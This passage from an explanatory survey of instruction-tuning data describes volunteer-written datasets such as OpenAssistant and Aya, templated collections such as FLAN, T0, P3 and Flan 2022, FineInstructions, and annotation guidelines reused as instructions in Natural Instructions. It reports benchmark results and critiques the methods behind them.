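| LLaMA 30B, tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 20% |
| LLaMA 30B, after RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 15% |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 72% |

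Kilcher and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that the tuned models consistently did better than their base models. Pythia's score on the language tasks fell very slightly. LLaMA's improved, but the comparison is with a base model twice as large, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Falcon's gain of about two points is the clearest. Instruction tuning can lower such scores, as Shi and colleagues found with Llama 2, so even Pythia's result isn't bad.

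Results on requests to an assistant are very mixed. When Falcon was tuned only on the threads that volunteers had ranked highest, the AI judge rated it above ChatGPT, but it solved 9% of the programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 72%. Adding other datasets raised Falcon's coding score and lowered its rating from the judge. OpenAssistant's conversations made up about a third of that mixture, and Dolly 15k supplied 14,250 of the roughly 88,000 examples.

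Reinforcement learning also helped less than it had helped InstructGPT. It raised LLaMA's rating from the judge by 89 points but lowered its coding score. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the ranking data was the cause. Unlike OpenAI's reward model, OpenAssistant's had learned from rankings of replies written by people, but it was then used to score replies written by a model. The team had not tested this explanation. If they are right, volunteers' rankings of each other's replies are a poor substitute for rankings of the model's own.

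### Writing, editing and reviewing in Aya

Translating English data is one way to get data in many languages, and the Aya team did a lot of it for the Aya Collection, a much larger set of templated and translated datasets. But translation has limits. Singh and colleagues give the example of a Dolly question about which is a species of fish, bleak or weary. Machine translation into Spanish turned the options into "discouraged or tired". Even a perfect translation leaves out what speakers of the other language might want to ask about. The organiser for Telugu, a language of southern India, tried to include as many poems as possible in a traditional form that children learn at school, because chatbots could provide little information about it.

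Aya's volunteers therefore wrote new pairs in their own languages, and the platform passed each person's work to others in three linked tasks:

1. A volunteer writes an instruction and a response from scratch.
2. Another volunteer gives the pair a thumbs up or down and edits it if it could be better.
3. A further volunteer compares the edited version with the earlier one and rates the change from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). After any rating below 5, the reviewer can edit the pair again.

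The second task also helped beginners. Many volunteers had no background in AI and didn't know what an instruction-response pair should look like. The team loaded about a million machine-translated pairs from existing datasets into the platform so that beginners could learn the format by correcting examples.

The finished dataset contains the following:

| Origin | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 |
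| Edits of pairs that volunteers had written from scratch | 43,641 |
| Edits of examples from templated datasets | 11,013 |
| Edits of machine translations | 7,757 |
| Edits of examples from xP3, an older multilingual instruction dataset | 2,859 |

The dataset keeps all the pairs from the first row, even those that someone later improved. As a result, 43,641 pairs are revised versions of other pairs in the dataset, and some are near-duplicates. An edit counted as a new pair if it changed at least five characters in total, so adding "very" and a space was enough. Without these revisions, the dataset has about 160,000 pairs.

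### A score for quality, and longer answers

Aya's first points system rewarded quantity. Volunteers received two points for a new pair and up to three for an edit, whether or not the work was any good. About halfway through the project, the team introduced the Aya Score:

Score = w₁ × E + w₂ × C

where E is the number of edits a person has made and C is the number of new pairs they have written. The weight w₂ is the share of thumbs up among the votes on their new pairs. The weight w₁ is their average rating as an editor minus 3, or zero if that would be negative. On the rating scale, 3 stands for no noticeable difference.

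A volunteer who has written 100 new pairs with 80% approval and made 50 edits with an average rating of 4.2 scores 1.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 140. A volunteer who makes 300 edits that reviewers find no better than the originals gets no points for them. An edit can be worth up to 2 points and a new pair only 1, so the formula favours people who are good at improving other people's work.

After the team introduced the score, volunteers contributed more and wrote much longer responses. Edits lengthened responses by 25% on average, and by 40% when another Aya volunteer had written the original pair. Many of the imported examples had one-word answers, and the team's guidelines encouraged volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

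It is less certain that the responses got better. Longer pairs had higher approval, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length accounts for about 7% of the variation. Volunteers had also read guidelines that asked for full sentences, and some may have approved of longer answers for that reason alone. Everyone got the score at the same time, so there was no comparison group without it.

The same problem affects the team's comparison of data sources. Volunteers approved of about 81% of Aya's original pairs and only about 50% of the examples from xP3. Because the volunteers were fluent speakers, their low approval of xP3 is a serious criticism. But they judged it by the standards of their own project, and a correct one-word answer would have done badly.

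### A few people write much of the data

The number of people who sign up for a volunteer project is a poor measure of how many do the work. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users wrote a significant share of OpenAssistant. Aya's 2,997 contributors are registered users, and its dataset covers 65 languages with an average of 24.75 people writing in each. That comes to about 1,600 people at most, since some may have written in more than one language, so close to half of the registered users probably have nothing in the final dataset.

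The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one annotator. A model that learns Zulu responses from this data learns one person's style, interests and mistakes. Singh and colleagues also worry that French data from a few people in France may cover French food and songs well but include little about Quebec, Togo or Senegal.

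Skew also undermines quality control. Aya's review depends on other people who work in the same language, so there is no review in languages with only one annotator, where that person's errors do the most damage. These languages can't be checked with the score either, because it is calculated from other people's votes.

Volunteers who contribute a lot can also misunderstand the task. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, using an extract from a text as the prompt and the next part of the text as the response. Such pairs teach a model to continue text instead of answering. Starting each prompt with a line such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have fixed them all. Singh and colleagues use the case to explain why they needed systematic review, but they expect that some pairs in the wrong format are in the release.

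Most volunteers don't stay long enough to become good at the work. Aya annotators were active for five days on average, usually soon after joining, and only a small fraction took part for the whole project. The organisers ran weekly introductions with examples of good and bad pairs, but because turnover was so high, they were always training beginners.

Some volunteers left for reasons that a leaderboard could not address. Burmese started well, with 35 volunteers, but contributions stopped suddenly because of the civil war in Myanmar. The organiser for Armenian had to drop out because of a conflict. Power cuts interrupted meetings. The team wanted to send T-shirts to committed volunteers, but delivery to Palestine would have cost $294 each, and no carrier they tried would ship to Somalia or Yemen.

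The amount of data for each language therefore had little to do with how many people speak that language. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most pairs, 14,597, more than three times as many as English. Its contributions were among the most evenly spread across annotators. Kurdish has 79 pairs. The team left out any language with fewer than 50 pairs, including some it had planned to cover, and added Wolof, which wasn't on the original list, because enough speakers volunteered. Aya had 84 language ambassadors who recruited speakers and watched for problems in their languages, and an energetic ambassador probably made a large difference.

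### Who volunteers

OpenAssistant surveyed its contributors through its channel on the chat service Discord and received 270 answers, from about 2% of them. Of the respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. People who were active on Discord at the time were more likely to answer, so the proportion of men among all volunteers could differ, but they were very likely a large majority. About 62% of respondents found the tasks enjoyable, 41% found them repetitive, and more than 95% were glad to have contributed.

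Aya's figures are more reliable because it asked for these details at registration. About 68% of its users were men and 28.5% were women, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* that the company's employees worked in 40 countries but were mostly men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

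How a project recruits volunteers also affects which languages its data covers. OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and 42.8% of its data is in English. Spanish is the other dominant language, because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. Aya at first let people sign in only through Discord, which hardly anyone uses in some countries. When the team added Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new countries. The team also made the platform work on phones, and 46% of users reached it through a mobile browser.

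Narrow recruitment matters more for some requests than others. A young programmer can summarize a Wikipedia passage well, but will probably write worse answers about childcare or chronic illness and may never think to ask about them. In its guidelines, OpenAssistant asked for prompts based on real needs, but these prompts could only reflect the needs of the people who had joined.

### Later use of the data

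People outside the original projects have continued to use volunteer-written data, partly because the licences allow it. The Aya team translated Dolly 15k into 101 languages and chose 200 of its prompts for a multilingual test, after reviewers removed questions that made sense only to Americans, such as why American football is called football when players mostly use their hands. Dolly 15k is still in circulation in 2026. AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, lists it as *Databricks Dolly 15k* in an entry updated on 17 August, which had 60 views and three downloads.

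## Data made by putting labelled datasets into templates

OpenAssistant, Aya and Databricks together collected a few hundred thousand messages and instruction-response pairs. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) already had many times that amount of labelled data. For years they had paid people to label text to train and test models on single tasks, and many of these datasets were free to download. A task template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills from each record of a labelled dataset, so one template can produce as many instruction-response pairs as the dataset has records.

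### One record, three pairs

Consider a record from a dataset for textual entailment, which researchers also call natural language inference or NLI. The premise is "A man is repairing a bicycle." and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep." The label is 2, which means that the premise contradicts the hypothesis. A 0 would mean that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and a 1 that the premise leaves the matter open. Three templates turn this record into three pairs:

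| Template | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| If "{premise}" is true, is it also true that "{hypothesis}"? | If "A man is repairing a bicycle." is true, is it also true that "The man is asleep."? | No |
| Read this: {premise} Now say whether this is true, false or impossible to tell: {hypothesis} | Read this: A man is repairing a bicycle. Now say whether this is true, false or impossible to tell: The man is asleep. | False |
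| A witness told me: "{premise}" My friend concluded: "{hypothesis}" Is my friend right? OPTIONS: right, can't tell, wrong | A witness told me: "A man is repairing a bicycle." My friend concluded: "The man is asleep." Is my friend right? OPTIONS: right, can't tell, wrong | Wrong |

The wording in the top row follows an example in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). The phrasing is slightly clumsy because the program pastes whole sentences into the middle of another.

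The number 2 would be a useless response, so each template comes with a list of answer words. The list for the template in the top row is "Yes", "Maybe", "No". The program counts from zero, so for label 2 it writes "No".

Templates can also contain simple logic. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for writing templates in a language normally used to build web pages. A template can include a condition so that the program skips unsuitable records. If a question has several correct answers, the program can pick one at random or make a pair for each.

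Many templates list the allowed answers in the instruction, which helps with a problem in testing. Researchers often score a classification task by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the allowed answers, such as "yes" and "no", and taking the most probable. But the model may spread the probability of an affirmative answer over "yes", "certainly" and "that's right", so "no" can score higher than "yes" even when an affirmative answer is more likely overall. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, therefore put the word OPTIONS and a list of answers at the end of each classification task. Nayak and colleagues found in early experiments that templates without such a list tended to do worse.

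A reversed template swaps the question and the answer. From the bicycle record, it could produce the instruction "Write a sentence that can't be true if a man is repairing a bicycle", with "The man is asleep." as the response. Reversed templates can also turn a film review dataset into requests to write a review, or a reading test into requests for a question that fits a given answer. This is an easy way to get more tasks from the same records, and it gives the model some practice at writing responses longer than one word.

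Labelled datasets vary so much in size that, without a limit, a few would supply most of the training examples. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 records from each dataset and gave no extra weight for records beyond the first 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 records therefore appeared as often as one with 3,000, and ten times as often as one with 300. Webson, Raffel and colleagues treated any dataset with more than 500,000 records as if it had 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so one with ten templates counted as 50,000.

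### FLAN in 2021

Wei and colleagues at Google used these methods to make FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 public datasets, up to three of which reversed the task. They then tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights. Tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many gradient steps as pretraining.

The FLAN paper tested the model on unseen tasks by holding out one of twelve task clusters from training at a time. For the entailment test, for example, it also held out the datasets on whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the tasks are so similar.

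FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples beat even GPT-3 with them. For these counts, the team used whichever FLAN template had done best on separate development data. The table instead shows averages over all the templates, along with the base model's scores, which are the better guide to the effect of tuning.

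| Test, with no examples in the prompt | Base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA, multiple-choice questions | 41.8% | 57.6% | 77.4% |
| RTE, textual entailment | 73.3% | 63.5% | 78.3% |
| English to French (BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations) | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| Winogrande, working out whom or what a word refers to | 68.3% | 70.2% | 67.3% |

The tuned model, FLAN, beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, and Winogrande was not one of the three. A base model already does this kind of task in pretraining, so an instruction adds little.

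Next, the team varied the tuning data. Scores on held-out tasks generally rose as they added clusters, and using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one barely helped. Including instructions mattered much more. Over four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, while a model tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, though part of this gap may come from testing that model with instructions, which it had never seen in tuning. Another model, tuned with only the name of the task and dataset before each input, averaged 47.0 when the test prompts had the same format.

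Instruction tuning improved the models with 68 and 137 billion weights on unseen tasks, but made the models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general.

### T0 and the Public Pool of Prompts

Evidence against this explanation came within weeks from T0, a model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Webson, Raffel and colleagues found that tuning improved performance on unseen tasks even in T0's smaller version, which has 3 billion weights.

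Thirty-six people from 24 institutions responded to an open call to researchers and contributed T0's templates, using the PromptSource software. By the time of the T0 paper, their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the instruction. Nayak and colleagues report that every template was reviewed before it entered the pool, and that contributors were asked for at least five to ten differently worded templates per dataset.

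The main T0 model has 11 billion weights and started from T5, a Google model in which one part processes the instruction and another writes the response. T0 is never trained to produce the instruction, so the effect is like full loss masking. Webson, Raffel and colleagues held out four kinds of task from training, including entailment and sentence completion. T0 did at least as well as GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets for these tasks.

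If anything, that comparison favours GPT-3. T0's score was the median over all the templates for a dataset, while GPT-3's came from a single prompt that its developers had probably chosen with care. The T0 team tried ten templates on GPT-3 for the RTE entailment test. OpenAI's published template scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53%, and guessing would score about 50%.

T0's results also differ from FLAN's on the value of extra templates. Going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 datasets, and adding the reversed templates raised it on 9 of 11. The T0 team thought the results differed because its templates were more varied than FLAN's. One, for example, is written as if by a website administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts that ask the same thing. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it,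 and the two models differ in many other ways.

The finding about small models has not held up as a general rule. T0's success could have been due to T5's unusual design and pretraining, but tuning also helped LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights that, like LaMDA-PT, has no separate part for the input. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that tuning raised its score on unseen classification tasks from 4% to 59%, though much of this gain probably came from learning to give answers in the right format.

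### The Flan 2022 collection

Google then merged most of the public collections into one, Flan 2022, which contains 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. It includes FLAN's data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, along with new data for dialogue, programming and reasoning. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) compared it with older collections by tuning the same 3-billion-weight T5 model on each. They tested the tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model had done worse than people. Each table cell gives the score without examples in the prompt, then the score with them.

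| Tuning data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| FLAN 2021 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

Flan 2022 gave the best results on every benchmark except BIG-Bench Hard without examples in the prompt. On MMLU, the small T5 model also outscored the 175-billion-weight version of OPT-IML, which Meta had trained on even more tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022, so the range of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. They suspect the formatting of the templates does, but the base models were also different.

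Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on random selections of tasks, ranging from 8 to the full set. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by about the same amount, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. On tasks that were in the training data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. The researchers warn against taking this as a reason to keep adding tasks, because many tasks from one source may add little.

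They also removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version of Flan 2022 | MMLU without examples | MMLU with examples | BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.3 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Without worked reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| Without reversed templates | 41.7 | 41.2 | 15.7 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 13.8 |
| Without few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 18.6 |

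Few-shot templates put worked examples into the instruction. Training on templates with and without examples improved the model's scores in both settings, although the team had expected practice with examples to make the model worse without them. As little as 5% of few-shot training data clearly improved the scores without examples, and 10% of data without examples improved the few-shot scores.

Responses with worked reasoning, which give the steps before the answer, made up a small part of the collection, but removing them lowered every average score in the team's comparison. The last column shows little about what each ingredient does, because the score fell by about half whichever one was missing. Removing reversed templates barely changed scores on tasks from the training data but lowered MMLU by 9 to 11 points.

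Flan-T5 was also a better starting point than plain T5 for single-task fine-tuning. It learned new tasks in fewer steps and reached higher scores. When very little training data was available, using Flan-T5 without further fine-tuning was sometimes better than fine-tuning T5.

### Templates in other languages

P3 is entirely in English. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) introduced xP3, which combines data in many languages with instructions in English. The project used xP3 to tune two families of models, BLOOMZ and mT0, ranging from 300 million to 176 billion weights. According to Singh and colleagues, xP3 has 81 million pairs in 46 languages, and 39% of it is in English.

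The Aya Collection is much larger, at 513 million pairs in 114 languages, and only 3.5% of it is in English. To make it, fluent speakers wrote templates in their own languages for 44 existing datasets, and the Aya team translated 19 datasets, with English data translated into 101 languages. The collection is about 2,500 times the size of the dataset that Aya's volunteers wrote by hand.

The total overstates the collection's coverage, since one English record can produce a hundred pairs with the same content. Singh and colleagues also say that hand-written templates often produce instructions and responses with little variety.

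### What the old datasets leave out

The most obvious weakness of templated data is that the responses are short. Much of the data comes from classification, where the response is a word or two. PromptSource also instructed template authors to put only the answer in the response and to move phrases such as "The answer is" to the instruction. That makes scoring easier, but a model trained on such data will tend to give users similarly short answers. FLAN and T0 also cut off responses at 256 tokens.

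The choice of tasks is a deeper problem. Researchers had labelled what they wanted to study and could easily score, such as entailment, sentiment and questions about a passage. People ask an assistant for advice, ideas and drafts, which have no single right label, and few ask whether one sentence entails another. P3 also left out programming languages, and the T0 mixture left out fields that need specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. The data suited the research tests of its time better than users. When OpenAI compared training on FLAN and T0 data with training on its contractors' demonstrations, the demonstrations produced the better assistant.

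The wording is also repetitive. FLAN has 620 templates. If a dataset contributes 30,000 records through ten templates, each template's fixed words appear about 3,000 times.

Many labelled datasets were also the standard tests for language models, and once a model has trained on them, they can't be used to test how it handles unseen tasks. T0 therefore has three versions. The main one leaves out the datasets that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-3, T0+ adds them, and T0++ also adds most of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Comparisons of T0++ with other models on these datasets should account for its training on them.

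Holding out a dataset during tuning also doesn't remove it from the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched LaMDA-PT's pretraining text for sequences of about 13 words that also appeared in their tests. For some tests, almost every example had a match, usually in the passage rather than in the question or answer. When they scored FLAN again on only the examples without a match, they found no general drop, though scores on two sentence-completion tests fell by more than 1%. The check is imperfect because some tests had very few examples without a match, but it suggests that memorised answers don't explain FLAN's results.

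### Training and testing with bad instructions

A good score on an unseen task suggests that the model has followed the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by replacing good instructions with bad ones for entailment, a task T0 had not been tuned on. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some described the task properly, while others described a different task, put an irrelevant sentence between the premise and the hypothesis, or gave no instruction at all.

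T0++ scored 78% on RTE with a proper instruction. It also scored 78% when the instruction was to say whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the instruction was replaced with a remark about Middle English inflections.

These cases are more extreme than the averages. When the models had seen no examples of the task, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other type, but smaller T0 models often didn't. When the researchers also gave models some examples, irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper ones for every model tested, including GPT-3. Leaving the instruction out usually did much more harm, so the models weren't ignoring the extra text.

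The answer words mattered far more than the instruction. ALBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on 32 examples, had a median accuracy 22 points lower when the answer words were reversed, so that "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence. T0 learned faster from a misleading instruction with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a correct one with "cat" and "dog".

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) found that people can do well with irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. People online were given two sentences with an irrelevant remark between them, and most worked out whether the second sentence followed from the first. When the remark was about Middle English, people were right 79% of the time, while T0++ and the largest T5-based Flan model scored 83%. A model that responds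 to the sentences as most people did is making a reasonable guess about what the user wants.

Misleading instructions gave a different result. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which entailment and the stated task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task a person or model had done. People followed the instructions. T0++ and the Flan model often judged entailment instead, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. When told to say whether two sentences had the same meaning, it judged entailment every time. The criticism of T0 therefore holds for misleading instructions but not for irrelevant ones.

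Kung and Peng changed the instructions in both training and testing. They reduced the description of each classification task in Super-NaturalInstructions to a list of the possible answers, and removed the descriptions of all other tasks. A small T5 model trained this way did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained on the full instructions. With LLaMA, the difference was about three points.

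A program that picked one of the allowed answers at random would score 42.6% on the classification tasks. The T5 model scored about 13% before tuning and 43% after training on one example per task, while the share of its answers in the right format rose from 27% to 97%. At this stage it had learned which answers were allowed, but was no better than chance at picking the right one. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, so it did eventually learn to choose somewhat better than chance.

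Kung and Peng's results don't show that these models can do without instructions, because their stripped-down prompts still contained one or two worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task. FLAN's test without instructions had no such examples, and the average fell by 18 points. A model seems to need something that identifies the task, but it may not matter much what that is.

Templated data probably encourages this. If a premise and a hypothesis nearly always come with an entailment question, the model can lower its loss by recognising the two sentences and paying little attention to the words around them. Reversed templates break this link by using the same record for different tasks. This could be one reason removing them from Flan 2022 hurt performance so much, although none of these studies tested it.

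The results may not apply to other kinds of data. Alpaca's training data came from an OpenAI model and not from templates. When Kung and Peng removed the details from its instructions, it lost only 3 points on classification but almost 10 on tasks that required free text, so its written answers evidently depended on those details. All these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and Kung and Peng tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. They are still good evidence that a model can score high on a classification test without relying closely on the instruction.

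### FineInstructions and templates from real queries

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, keep the idea of a template but replace both the researchers' wording and the labelled datasets. Their templates come from questions that people really asked, and the answers come from ordinary documents. The process has five steps:

1. The team collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and older instruction datasets. They removed harmful queries and ones that overlapped with common benchmarks.
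2. A small language model turned the remaining queries into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with blanks. One template is a request for free apps that convert files from one format to another, with blanks for the formats. The model also described the kind of document that could fill each template.
3. A search system compared each document with these descriptions and picked six suitable templates. It looked at different parts of the document separately, so that the questions wouldn't all be about the opening.
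4. Another small model filled in the blanks and answered the question with passages from the document. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied text, which limits how much the model can invent.
5. A third model rated each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those with a 4 or 5.

Applying this method to one large collection of web documents produced about 1.08 billion pairs from 4.3 million templates, or roughly 250 pairs per template. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the data. The data is still less varied than one would expect from these numbers, because about half the pairs come from a single collection of search questions and another 27% from Reddit.

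This was enough data for Patel and colleagues to train models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on instruction-response pairs alone, instead of starting from a base model. They compared these models with others trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents or from other rewritten versions of them. The table gives the results for about 300 billion tokens. MixEval combines questions from older benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101 rates answers out of 10. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the FineInstructions model in AlpacaEval.

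| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard version | MT-Bench-101 | Wins for FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 18.4% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Mixture of rewriting tasks | 24.5% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | – |

On a smaller collection of 23 billion tokens, the MixEval score rose from 17.8% with the original documents to 31.7% with FineInstructions.

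The comparison with the original documents is a little unfair, because the tests consist entirely of requests and a model trained only on documents hasn't been trained to answer them. The comparison with generated questions and answers is more informative, because both models were trained to answer requests. The model trained on FineInstructions scored about six points higher on MixEval and won three quarters of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Patel and colleagues think this is because real queries are more varied.

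The FineInstructions models have the opposite fault to FLAN's. They consistently write long answers and give short ones a low probability, so the team avoided tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The team also accepts that ordinary pretraining would probably produce a better predictor of text. None of the models in the table was instruction-tuned after this training, so the results don't show whether FineInstructions would beat the usual method of pretraining on documents and then tuning on a much smaller set of pairs.

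## Annotation guidelines used as the instructions

Crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, produced many labelled datasets. Researchers wrote annotation guidelines for them, with rules, warnings and examples to explain the job. These guidelines are already instructions that people have followed, so a developer who has both the guidelines and the workers' answers can make instruction-response pairs without inventing a template.

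### What guidelines contain that templates lack

People write templates to fit finished data, but they write annotation guidelines before the data exists, so that different annotators will do a task in the same way. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) point out in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* that even experts label the same text differently until someone has decided what counts, how to treat borderline cases and where a labelled phrase should start and end.

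*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the annotation guidelines for DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning about a passage, with a template from the Public Pool of Prompts. The template contains the passage, the question and the words "Can you tell me the answer?" The guidelines require each answer to be a number, a date or a phrase copied from the text. A phrase can have at most five words, and commas separate multiple phrases. Dates must be in the order day, month, year, so "January 11th, 1992" would be wrong under the guidelines, although the template would allow it.

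Guidelines also warn against mistakes. Workers writing questions for Quoref, another reading test, were told to avoid any that someone could answer without understanding the paragraph. A person who writes a template afterwards sees only the questions that were kept, so they have little reason to think of this rule.

Guidelines still leave things out. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if new annotators need training after reading the guidelines, the guidelines must have gaps. A model given only the guidelines may therefore know less about the task than the annotators did.

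### How Natural Instructions was made

Mishra and colleagues used this idea to make a dataset called Natural Instructions, in five steps:

1. They chose nine datasets, mostly of questions and answers, and asked the authors for their guidelines and the workers' raw annotations.
2. They split the guidelines into minimal tasks. Workers on QASC, a dataset of science questions, had gone through seven steps, which included combining two facts, writing a question and writing wrong answers to it. MC-TACO, a dataset about time, had 19 steps. The researchers left out any step that involved a model.
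3. One researcher copied the content of the guidelines into a fixed schema and another checked it. They corrected errors, cut repetition, and added negative examples and explanations where these were missing.
4. They recovered the inputs and outputs of each task from the workers' annotations. Every dataset stored these differently, which is the main reason a single task could take more than a day of work.
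5. An annotator checked the result with the authors of the original dataset, usually over about three rounds.

The table shows the schema for one task from MC-TACO, with the wording shortened.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Writing questions that need common sense about how long events last |
| Definition | Write a question about the duration of an event in the given sentence. Brushing teeth, for instance, takes a few minutes. |
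| Emphasis and caution | The question can have more than one correct answer. |
| Things to avoid | Questions whose answer is stated in the sentence |
| Positive example | Sentence: Jack played basketball after school and was then very tired. Question: How long did Jack play basketball? |
| Reason | The question is about the duration of an event. |
| Negative example | Sentence: He spent two hours on his homework. Question: How long did he do his homework? |
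| Reason | The sentence already gives the answer. |
| Prompt | Ask a question about duration based on the sentence. |

A negative example can also include a suggestion for fixing it. To make a training pair, a program puts these fields in front of a new sentence, and the response is the question a worker wrote for that sentence.

The finished dataset has 61 tasks and 193,000 pairs, with at most 6,500 pairs per task. Sixteen tasks ask for an answer, thirteen for a question, twelve for a classification, ten for a small change to a text, eight for a wrong answer and two for verification. Several of these, such as writing a plausible wrong answer, are intermediate steps in building a dataset, so someone who writes templates from the finished data could easily miss them. Independent annotators tried 240 examples and got more than 96% right, so the rewritten instructions were clear enough for people.

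### People wrote the responses

Mishra and colleagues took the responses in Natural Instructions from human annotations. They put guidelines into language models' prompts only to test the models. The August 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook reprints the DROP guidelines and mistakenly says that a language model was prompted with them to generate the training data. The confusion may come from those tests.

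O'Connor's (2025) slides for a university course, *Instructions and Alignment*, repeat the mistake by reproducing the textbook passage. Developers can also have a model write examples from guidelines, but that is a separate method, and the experiments on Natural Instructions don't show how well it works.

### BART on unseen tasks

Mishra and colleagues tuned BART, a model with 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, two of each kind. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of BART given only the inputs scored 13, and one also given the full instructions scored 32. Separate models trained on each test task averaged 66, so the instructions closed about a third of the gap.

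The gain may be slightly smaller than this, because the researchers' scores for the six kinds of task average 15.5 for the model without instructions, not the reported 13. In every other row, the reported average matches the listed scores.

In this test, BART had usually practised other tasks of the same kind, and sometimes other tasks from the same dataset. The researchers therefore also held out larger groups:

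| Held out from training | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 random tasks | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All QASC tasks | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only QASC's question-writing task | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions helped in every case, but BART did much worse when its training included no question-writing tasks. Adding more training tasks helped only the model that was given instructions, because without them the input didn't specify what a new task was.

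Mishra and colleagues emphasise that BART beat GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times its size, but this comparison is weak. BART lost when they held out all the question-writing tasks. They also limited GPT-3's answers to 16 tokens, which is too short for many questions. And they ran GPT-3 on an OpenAI engine named davinci-instruct, which they describe as not fine-tuned, although the name suggests that OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. In an appendix, they report scores on Quoref questions of 13 for plain GPT-3 and 47 for an instruct version. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a small tuned model performs against a large base model.

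### Which parts of the guidelines helped

The next experiment gave BART different parts of the schema. Every row from "Prompt only" down includes the one-sentence prompt.

| Instruction | Writing questions | Answering | Classification | Wrong answers | Small changes | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 33 | 7 | 13 |
| Prompt only | 27 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 34 | 9 | 20 |
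| With definition | 35 | 24 | 50 | 25 | 36 | 7 | 30 |
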